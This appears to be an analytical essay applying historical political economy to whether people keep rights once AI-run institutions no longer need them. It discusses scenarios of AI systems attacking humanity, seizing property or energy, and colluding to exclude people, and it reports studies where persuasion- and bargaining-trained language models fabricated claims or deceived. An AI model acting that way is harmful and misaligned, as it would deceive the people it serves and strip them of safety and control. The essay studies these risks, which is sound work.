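The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites shared the vote to avoid revolution. Paying the poor more would have been cheaper, but the poor could revolt only at certain moments, such as after a lost war or during a slump, and they knew the payments would stop once the moment passed. The vote made the promise of future redistribution credible because it let the poor set taxes themselves in later years.

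Suppose a poor person earns *y* a year, taxes on the rich can add at most *T*, and a successful revolt would bring *r* a year. A revolt is possible in any given year with probability *q*, and people value next year's income at a fraction *β* of this year's. Temporary payments cannot prevent a revolt, but the vote can, when

*y* + *T*[1 − *β*(1 − *q*)] < *r* < *y* + *T*

The left side is the yearly value of getting payments only when a revolt is possible. Suppose *y* is 10, *T* is 5, *r* is 14 and *β* is 0.9. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the payments are worth 10.95 a year, so the elite has to offer the vote, which is worth 15. If a revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, they are worth 14.55, and the elite can keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while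 a small oligarchy stayed in control.

There is good evidence that elites feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first reform bill in 1831, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, and Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918 after protests that they took for the start of a revolution. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of voting rights around the world, concludes that elites gave poorer classes the vote in response to revolutionary threats. The evidence on what the poor then gained is weaker. *Franchise extension and fiscal structure in the United Kingdom 1820-1913* finds no compelling evidence that extending the vote increased redistribution.

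In this account, all the outsiders' leverage comes from *r*, what they could take by force. If autonomous weapons could put down any revolt, *r* would fall to zero, and the elite would have no reason to offer payments or votes. Even a successful revolt would gain the rebels little if they couldn't run the data centres they seized.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that an elite cannot take the vote back. But France's elite, which introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. Similarly, people might secure rights from AI-run institutions while they can still revolt, then lose those rights once they no longer can.

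### Elites that wanted better government

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) show in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that an elite can gain from sharing the vote even when outsiders pose no threat. When few people vote, politicians can win by buying the support of a majority of those voters, and they neglect projects that would benefit everyone.

Suppose 100 citizens have one unit of money each, and 50 of them can vote. If the government taxes away all the money to build sewers, every citizen gets a benefit worth 3. But a party can instead promise slightly more than 3 units to each of 33 voters and win by 33 votes to 17. The other 17 voters lose their money and get nothing. If all 100 citizens can vote and do, 33 bribed voters are no longer a majority, so both parties promise sewers. Each of the original 50 voters then gets a benefit worth 3, so any of them who wasn't sure of being among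 the 33 should have favoured extending the vote.

British cities badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, and epidemics that began in London's poor East End spread to the wealthy west. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. This fits the argument, though cities growing so fast would probably have spent more on sewers under any electorate. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may also have played a part.

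Lizzeri and Persico's account is the most encouraging one for people whom nobody needs, because the outsiders in their example have no power. They help the elite by being numerous and wanting the same sewers. But AI systems can't catch cholera, so they wouldn't share that reason for wanting sewers. Lizzeri and Persico prove that when there is no worthwhile public good to provide, everyone in the elite opposes a wider vote, because newcomers would only take a share of the spoils. AI-run institutions would share some interests with people, such as avoiding nuclear war. But if they wanted to make patronage more expensive, they could give votes to more AI-run institutions instead of to people.

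### New wealth against old land

The political scientists Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that pressure to widen access to government comes from people who are growing rich but have no political power. A factory owner fears that the ruling landowners will tax or seize his profits, so he demands a share in government. The landowners are more likely to agree if he and others like him could win a fight. In the basic version of Ansell and Samuels's model, the poor majority takes no part.

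Ansell and Samuels therefore expect income inequality created by new industries to make democracy more likely, and unequal landholding to make it less likely. In their data, which begin in 1850, an autocracy with very high income inequality is four to six times as likely to democratise in a given year as one with very low income inequality. Very unequal landholding makes democratisation eight to twelve times less likely. Neither effect is statistically significant once they control for both fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. The transitions they explain lead mostly to partial democracy, which in their model includes factory owners but not the poor.

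If AI took over most production, the new wealth would belong to AI firms, or perhaps to AI systems that owned property. These owners would have the most to lose from seizure and would be the most able to resist it. Existing governments might well respond by extending new rights to AI-run institutions. People would be in the landowners' position until they lost power, and then in that of the poor majority.

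### Land reform as a weapon

Rulers sometimes give to the poor in order to ruin other rich people. In 1968, General Juan Velasco took power in Peru with the support of officers who resented the landed families' influence over the army. Albertus reports in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* that the military government had expropriated about 15,000 properties, covering 45% of all farmland, by 1980. Before the reform, the largest 1% of landowners had held 80% of private land.

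The seizures destroyed a rival elite and showed the officers that Velasco would not abandon them for the landowners. The land went mainly to people who already worked on the estates and could have organised against the regime. The reform left out landless workers and indigenous communities, who were the poorest people in the countryside and posed the least threat to the generals.

This was part of a wider pattern. According to *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022), centralised dictatorships make land reform easier, particularly when the elite is split, a condition Albertus stresses. *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* (2015), a chapter of his book, counts 54 episodes of redistribution in 45 countries outside Latin America since 1900. In more than 80% of them, the rulers had split from the landed elite and faced few institutional constraints.

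Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, explains why heavy checks and balances make land redistribution less likely. A legislature can cut off the money for reform, a court can strike it down, and officials loyal to the landowners can obstruct it. The poor in these cases gained when one elite was free to crush another, which counts against the expectation that checks among elites protect the poor.

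An AI power that seized a rival's data centres would have less reason to give them away than Velasco had to give away the estates he seized. His officers couldn't farm nearly half the country's land themselves, and they needed the estate workers to stay calm, whereas an AI power could run the data centres itself. It might still hand disputed assets to people if other AI powers would fight to stop it from keeping them, since human owners would be too weak to threaten any AI power. But the AI powers might prefer to divide the assets among themselves.

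### Paying the supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory explains how rulers treat people in terms of whose support the rulers need. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, of size *S*, as everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the smallest group of them whose support keeps the leader in power. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or provide public goods that benefit everyone.

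Suppose the leader has a budget *B*, and spending all of it on a public good would give each person a benefit worth *v*. The coalition prefers the public good when

*v* > *B*/*W*

In their example, the budget is $1,000 and the public good is worth $20 to each person. Members of a coalition of 10 prefer private payments of $100 each, but members of a coalition of 100 could get only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. Preferences switch at 50 members, where the private payment would also be worth $20 to each.

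People outside the coalition don't affect this choice, but they still benefit from a public good when the leader provides one. If the coalition consisted of AI-run firms, *v* would be the good's value to those firms. Clean air might be worth a great deal to people but nothing to the firms, in which case *v* would be zero and even a very large coalition wouldn't want to pay for it. But the firms might want reliable electricity and secure networks, which could also benefit people.

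*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether these concepts suit autocracies without working rules for choosing a leader. AI-run institutions might also lack such rules, which would make *S* and *W* hard to count. The basic claim that rulers reward those they depend on would still apply.

| Account | What outsiders supplied | Could people supply it to AI-run institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Robinson | A threat of revolt | Probably not against autonomous weapons |
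| Lizzeri and Persico | Enough votes to make patronage too expensive | Only if votes still counted and both wanted the same public goods |
| Ansell and Samuels | New wealth and the strength to defend it | Some owners could for a time |
| Albertus | Acquiescence, and somewhere to put a rival's land | Perhaps as harmless owners of disputed assets |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Support the ruler could not do without | Not if AI systems supplied it instead |

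### Strong checks that guarded only insiders

Before the partitions, Polish nobles made up less than a tenth of the population but had some of the strongest checks on royal power in Europe. From 1505, the king could not make new laws without parliament's consent. Nobles elected the king, and from 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed.

Most of the rest were peasants, and the nobles used their power to bind them to the land. A law of 1496 restricted peasants' right to leave their villages, and in 1520 parliament required them to work for their lord without pay for at least one day a week. By the eighteenth century, many owed several days a week. In 1518, peasants on nobles' estates lost the right to complain to the royal courts. The king might have had reason to side with the peasants against the nobles, but because of the checks on his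 power, he could offer the peasants little.

The peasants' position improved when rivals needed their support. In 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko, the leader of an uprising against Russia, granted serfs personal freedom and reduced their unpaid work, partly because he needed soldiers. The uprising failed. When Polish nobles led another revolt in 1863, the rebels promised peasants land. The following year the tsar made the peasants a better offer, giving those in Russian Poland better terms than peasants in Russia had received. He weakened the rebellious nobles at the same time, much as Velasco later weakened Peru's landowners.

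The United States had a similar balance among insiders. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of the enslaved population counted toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives, which also affected presidential elections. The people with the least power therefore added to the power of those who enslaved them. A state with 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved people counted as having 420,000, which gave it 40% more weight than its free population alone. In 1793, the slave states held 47 of the 105 House seats, but would have held about 33 if only free people had counted.

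Congress also kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal, for example by admitting Maine in 1820 and Missouri in 1821. This balance let the slave states block antislavery laws in the Senate until 1850, and it helped keep the peace between the two groups of states. Meanwhile, the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to 3.2 million in 1850.

Slavery ended only after the balance had collapsed into civil war. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, which needed them. After the war, the Republican Party needed votes in the South, and it gave Black men there the right to vote. Northern politicians later lost interest, and Southern states took the right away. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

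Serfs and enslaved people were useful to those who ruled them, so usefulness alone does not bring rights. They could rarely withhold their work or offer it to a rival, and they gained most when war or revolt let them do so. People would have even less to offer AI-run institutions that did not need them.

Strong checks make any change difficult, so they tend to preserve whatever rights exist when they take hold. This favours people today over Polish serfs and enslaved Americans, who started with almost no rights, because many people now have extensive ones. A human veto could help preserve people's current rights, but only if AI-run institutions continued to obey it.

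### States that live on oil

States funded by oil are the closest example of governments that do not need their citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He estimated that a state as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale because of its oil. Such states can tax lightly, spend generously and pay for large security forces.

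Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached a different conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and compared each country with its own past. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and some results suggested that it made them more democratic. Their method deals better with the possibility that oil states were already unusual before they found oil.

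Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over most of the profits from foreign companies. This is plausible, because a government still depends on taxpayers if foreign companies keep the oil money. But they proposed the 1970s cutoff after Haber and Menaldo had published their results, so it is a less convincing test. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI profits on citizens' influence would depend on how much of the money reached the state.

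*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) examines what governments do when they fear a revolution. Free speech and freedom of assembly make an economy more productive, but they also help people organise a revolt. Suppose restricting them cuts tax revenue by 10%. A government that raises all 100 units of its revenue from taxes loses 10 units, while one that gets 90 of its 100 units from oil loses only 1.

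Their statistical tests fit this reasoning. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with plenty of money from natural resources or foreign aid cut back public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without such money provided more public goods and became more democratic. A state funded by the profits of AI firms would resemble the first group, unless those firms needed the freedoms the state wanted to restrict.

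Oil states can still treat their citizens generously. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending on housing, jobs and other benefits, but did not offer its citizens an elected parliament. The spending looks like the temporary payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and a government with a reliable AI-run army would have less need to make them.

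Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Its experience suggests that established institutions can survive a large inflow of money from outside the tax system. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and relies on them as workers, soldiers and officials, so its experience does not show whether democracy would survive if the state stopped depending on them in all these ways at once.

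### What might outlast human usefulness

A weaker AI power might defend outsiders, whatever they supplied, because it feared being the next to lose its rights. Selectorate theory gives some reason to doubt this. A member of the winning coalition who helps a challenger take power has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new coalition. For a coalition of 10, that chance is 1% if the selectorate has 1,000 members and 50% if it has 20.

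Insiders who are easy to replace tend to stay loyal to the ruler, even if they get little in return. They would be more secure if the selectorate, the pool from which the ruler draws supporters, were smaller, so they have a reason to keep outsiders out. A weak AI power that feared being replaced might likewise help a stronger one exclude humans from power.

The historical record is more mixed. Polish nobles defended one another against the king, who from the 1430s could not imprison a noble without a court judgment. Any noble could imagine being the king's next target, but none expected to become a serf, so their fear did not lead them to protect peasants. In the United States, the House of Representatives refused to consider antislavery petitions between 1836 and 1844. Many Northerners who cared little about enslaved people objected because the rule threatened their own right to petition.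 This brought the antislavery movement new supporters, though slavery lasted another two decades.

Outsiders seem to be safer when an attack on them also threatens insiders' rights, because insiders fear being next. AI powers could avoid that threat to themselves by agreeing that only humans may lose their rights. They would have more to fear from a rule that let the strong take from anyone no longer useful, since newer AI systems might soon make them obsolete too.

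Moral conviction can also lead elites to help people who have little to offer them. In 1833, Britain's parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Enslaved people in the colonies could not vote in British elections, and freeing them was expensive. A large slave revolt in Jamaica had added to the pressure, but so had decades of campaigning by people in Britain who stood to gain nothing.

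Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered for women's suffrage in Britain, though *Conquered or Granted?* attributes votes for women to electoral calculation. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that values explain why poorer men got the vote. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany became democracies only after the First World War brought unrest.

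Moral conviction would protect people only if the AI systems running an institution had it, or if the institution's owners had it and could still make those systems act on it. People with moral convictions also tend to compromise with the powerful. When Britain abolished slavery in 1833, it spent £20 million on compensation, about 40% of the government's annual budget, and paid all of it to the slaveholders. Most of the people it freed had to keep working for them, largely unpaid, until 1838.

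## Rivals that must win human approval

Political parties that need votes and firms that need customers have a reason to please people they don't care about. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this kind of competition can serve a person almost perfectly even when no competitor shares her goals. This is the strongest formal support for the hope that rivalry among AI systems protects people.

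In the model, a user must choose an action, and several AI advisers know things about it that she doesn't. For example, a doctor might consult AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system prefers effective treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has one manufacturer, the systems are biased towards different drugs, and averaging their goals cancels out the biases and leaves the doctor's own goal.

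A utility function gives every outcome a score according to how much somebody wants it. The convex hull of several utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The theorems require the user's utility function to lie in or near the convex hull of the advisers' functions. In symbols, there must be weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that

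|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*. *U*ᵢ is the utility of adviser *i*, *u* is the user's utility, and *ε* is the largest mismatch that remains.

### Three guarantees

AI providers first commit to how their models will behave, and the user then decides how to use them. The theorems describe what the user gets in any equilibrium, a situation in which no provider would gain by changing its model while the others kept theirs.

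In the first theorem, the user consults all the advisers, knows how each behaves and draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. If a single perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to the best action, her expected utility is at most 2*ε* below what that adviser would have given her.

The second theorem allows for a less capable user, who reports her current estimates honestly and is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. It assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, meaning that each adds less for someone who already has the other. Besides the 2*ε*, she loses some amount from errors in her estimates and at most ln|*A*|/*λ* from her unreliable choices, where |*A*| is the number of actions and *λ* measures how reliably she picks the better ones.

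In the third theorem, the user tests all the advisers and then relies only on the one that serves her best on average, much as a company might sign a contract with one AI provider. Her loss is again at most 2*ε*, and this holds regardless of how much an adviser could teach her.

The advisers have to respond to one another, because having different biases is not enough. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer with opposite aims, and scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. She averages only 5/3 if each lawyer chooses what to reveal as though the other didn't exist, but 2 in equilibrium, where each lawyer responds optimally to the other.

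### A user who cares about cost and safety

Suppose a user is buying a car and cares equally about cost and safety. One adviser cares only about cost and the other only about safety. Her utility is exactly halfway between theirs, so *ε* is 0. Dozens of cars are poor on both counts and she can't tell them apart, so following either adviser is better than guessing. Three cars stand out:

| Car | Cost adviser's score | Safety adviser's score | User's score |
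|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Safest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If each adviser recommends its own favourite, the user gets 5 whichever one she follows. If she follows the safety adviser, the cost adviser scores 0, but it can win her over by recommending the balanced car, which raises its score to 7. If she follows the cost adviser, the safety adviser has the same reason to switch. Once both recommend the balanced car, neither can draw her away with a worse one.

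The proof of the third theorem generalises this. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities matches the user's own utility, so if she is getting less than she could, that average is also lower than it could be. At least one adviser would therefore gain by offering her the best advice, and she would choose that adviser as soon as it did.

Collina and colleagues tested whether real preferences lie near such a hull. In one test, a language model played the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, and the researchers made 100 advisers by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of advisers had about 52% less error than the best single adviser. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was 71–75%, although a simple average of the advisers did worse than the best one. Combinations of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any single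 model did. The researchers fitted the weights to preferences they already knew, so these tests show that a good combination exists but not that competition would find it.

They also simulated the competition itself in small games with up to five or six advisers. The user never did worse than the theory guarantees, though she sometimes did no better. Adding a second adviser usually helped her considerably.

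### When every adviser shares a bias

The result can change if a fourth car scores only 4 for cost and 4 for safety but pays every adviser a commission worth 7. Each adviser then gets 11 if the user buys it, more than from any other car. If both recommend it, she gets 4, and neither adviser has any reason to offer her something better. With equal weights, *ε* rises from 0 to 3.5, and the guarantee of 7 − 2*ε* falls to zero. Competition no longer rules out this bad result, although she could still get the balanced car, because if both advisers start out recommending it, neither gains by switching alone.

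More advisers would help only if some of them lacked the bias. Collina and colleagues show that when developers all try to match the user's goals and their errors are random, the average of enough AI systems comes close to those goals. With ten possible actions and ten states of the world, 415 independently trained systems would be enough to bring the average within 0.1 of the user's goals on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. If all the systems shared an error on top of the random ones, the average would settle on the wrong goals however many systems there were. Developers who train on similar data with similar methods could easily produce systems with the same errors.

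In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the result to many users who differ from one another. They find that each user can do well if providers tailor their models to each user. If a provider has to offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which the models give users no useful information, because advice that helps one user may lead another to do something the provider dislikes. Openly downloadable models, which Naam favours as a safeguard against monopoly, are also the same for everyone, so the guarantee that each user can do well is weaker for them.

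### When no person chooses

All three theorems depend on the user choosing the action, and in the third she also chooses the adviser. The cost adviser recommends the balanced car only because it can't buy the cheapest one for her. If it could, it would do so regardless of what she thought of its advice.

Suppose an AI-run power company buys turbines from competing AI-run manufacturers. The theorems could still hold, but with the power company as the user. Competition would push the manufacturers to serve the power company's goals, and the people living near the power station would benefit only where their interests happened to match the company's.

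People would then have to rely on whatever else the institutions needed from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as a bargain over resources. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that an AI can produce without people. Competing AIs that don't care about people would bid the human share of resources up to at most 1 − *θ*, because an AI does better alone if people get more than that.

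If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before AI. Competition could give them that much until *θ* reached 0.75, but their share would fall to nothing once AI was fully independent. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of bidding against one another. In Mohseni's model, people who are no longer needed can stay as well off as before only if they can impose large losses on the AI or it cares about them.

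Between these extremes, people might let AI assistants shop, hire or even vote for them. The protection described by the theorems would then apply to the assistant's goals. This would be good for its owner if the assistant shared her goals and judged the offers well.

### Winning approval by misleading people

The theorems also assume that users judge advisers by how well their advice turns out. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when an audience judges messages only by their appeal. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A third model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time, explained their reactions and picked a favourite. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning messages, and another also taught them to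 predict the audience's reactions.

The paper's abstract pairs some of the gains with increases in deception from a different model or training method. The table pairs results from the same model, trained on the audience's reactions:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28%, then 2.60% |
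| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08%, then 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66%, then 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78%, then 5.53% |

Harmful content, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The models had been instructed to stay truthful, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information didn't mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

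Most messages still had none of these problems, and the results depended partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, populism and misleading sales claims increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The experiments therefore suggest that competition can reward deception, but not that it always will.

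Later work found a larger effect under stronger pressure. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, the models made up about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also made up more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

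Honest methods such as logical argument were also persuasive, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for misleading ones gave the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness. Competition for approval can therefore work much better with a referee, if the referee can detect deception and has a reason to punish it.

The same problem appears when AI agents deal with one another. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language models that bargained more profitably also deceived more, although nobody rewarded them for deception itself. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market, adding warrants to a reputation system nearly eliminated deception by sellers facing higher fees or debt. The warrants were much less effective in a price war, which suggests that fierce competition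 can undermine rules meant to prevent deception.

### Competing for an AI's choice

People who sell their work to AI-run institutions would have to win the approval of AI systems, and those systems may prefer one another's writing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, tested five language models by asking them to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

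| Item described by GPT-4 and by a person | Language models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

If GPT-4's descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For films described by the weaker GPT-3.5, people and models made nearly the same choices. The comparison is preliminary because it used only 13 human raters, and the models are now old.

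Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the study's results from its raw counts and confirmed the main finding, but detected no tendency for models to favour their own writing over other models'. The estimated effect was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, whereas models and people differed by 41 to 59 points in how often they chose GPT-4's product descriptions.

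This helps people in one respect, because someone who has any good model write her application may do well with all the AI systems that read it. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of such help a "gate tax" on people who would otherwise write for themselves. They also warn that AI-run firms might come to trade mainly with one another if the firms kept the best models for themselves. People might not be able to overcome this by doing good work. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that AI agents choosing between software tools gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise, and that praise sometimes led them to choose tools that couldn't do the job.

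If the bias cost firms money, competition could correct it. A firm whose AI kept rejecting good human suppliers would lose money, and a rival with better judgment could hire those suppliers cheaply. Laurito and colleagues note that in the economist Gary Becker's theory, perfect competition wears away the effect of biased employers, but that the bias can last in later models with less perfect markets. Even in Becker's theory, a rival has to be free of the bias to profit from others' mistakes. Żatuchin's results suggest that, at least among these five AI models, rivals would tend to make the same mistake.

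## Shelter under laws that AI powers keep for themselves

People who could no longer sell anything to AI-run institutions might still own land, shares and savings. AI powers that traded with one another would need rules of property and contract for their own dealings, and those rules might incidentally protect people's holdings too.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), compares life among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retired newcomer has few skills to offer, so she cares mostly about whether the locals will respect her property, and she doesn't need them to share her values. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a very rich robot economy, provided the robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves. His conclusion depends mostly on that condition, because AI-run firms could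 have excellent courts for their own disputes and no court in which a person could sue them.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, points out that AI systems that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better than ones that merely traded with them. But this requires developers to succeed in giving AI systems those values, whereas law can restrain any system that gains by obeying it. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could also pay younger ones, by contract, to keep particular loyalties. One objection in the discussion there is that property is only a social convention. AI powers would therefore need some reason to keep applying that convention to people.

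### Peace through trade

Trade could provide that reason. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humanity as one player and AI systems with partly conflicting goals as the other. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property, so an owner who dislikes its goals can switch it off or retrain it, with the backing of the courts and police. Either would defeat the system's goals, so it has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have the same reason. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

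| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks too, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it.

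Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People and AI systems could then make ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine formula, which courts could enforce one at a time. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to trade.

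The result depends on the model's assumption that the 5,000 an attacker wins replaces everything it has already earned from trade. If an attacker kept those earnings, only future deals would give it a reason to hold back. In that case, an AI would do best to trade while people were useful and then attack, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

Impatience is also a bigger problem than Salib and Goldstein allow. They suggest that if players value later deals less, peace usually just needs more rounds to become the better choice. But if each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, all the deals the two sides could ever make are worth only 300 in total. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06% with each deal.

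Peace also depends on people staying useful. Salib and Goldstein think people might stay useful even if AI systems were better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computing power might hire people for similar reasons, since people don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do better to take the energy people use and let them starve.

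Salib told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the argument applies only to AI systems of moderate strength, because weak ones pose no threat and a war would not endanger strong enough ones. The article also accepts that the rights would not keep people safe once people had nothing to offer. The model treats all AI systems as one player, so it leaves out any protection that rivalry among them might provide.

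### The fear of being next

Rivalry is central to a different argument for the same rights. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, assumes that people have become mere owners whose work nobody wants. His argument for their safety has four premises:

1. AI powers that trade and invest need secure property and contracts among themselves.
2. If they took people's property, each would have more reason to fear that others would take its own.
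3. That fear would cost each of them more than its share of the spoils was worth.
4. No alternative rule would let them take from people without causing the fear.

Therefore, they leave people's holdings alone.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

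Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–1921. The government seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%, according to figures he gives in an interview. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was only one cause. The Bolsheviks also took grain from the peasants who grew it, which gave them a direct reason to grow less. Taking from idle owners would reduce output only if it frightened productive people.

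A little arithmetic shows how much fear would be enough. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all property, and the AI powers divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI power's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose too that its property was safe before, and that the seizure creates a chance *d* that it will later lose everything. Taking part pays when

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *h*) > 1

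which is true whenever *d* is smaller than *h*. If people own 5% of everything, a 6% chance of being next is enough to protect them. If they own 0.1%, a chance of one in 500 is enough. But if they own 90%, an AI power gains from the seizure even with an 80% chance of losing everything later. (Lost trade and investment would make seizure somewhat less attractive in each case.)

By this reasoning, people are in most danger while they still own nearly everything and AI powers have just become strong enough to take it. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an extreme case, a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold the real power there. The prediction is convincing, but it depends partly on how much the mice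 own, and mice that owned only a single garden might keep it for much longer.

Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. Giving them property rights would speed up the dilution that Beren described, but every lawful purchase would also leave less property for them to seize. AI-run firms wouldn't need new rights, since corporations can already own property, make contracts and sue.

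### Who expects to become useless

The size of *d* depends on whether an AI power can imagine itself in people's position. Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that an AI economy could cut out only those who did nothing useful. People who produced nothing would differ from the AI systems doing all the work much more than Alaskans differ from other Americans.

Assadi replied that there would be many grades of AI. The weakest useful ones would see that better models would one day make them obsolete too, perhaps with savings they wanted to keep. Under a rule that only the productive may own property, they would eventually lose those savings. Young workers have a similar reason to respect pensions, because most expect to grow old.

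The comparison with retired people makes the argument look stronger than it is. Retired people also have votes and children who love them, and Assadi does not want to rely too much on the comparison because people have special norms about the old. It also fits an individual AI system better than an AI-run institution. A firm that replaces last year's model with this year's keeps its property and never has to retire. But firms do fail, and the owners of a declining firm would want to keep what is left.

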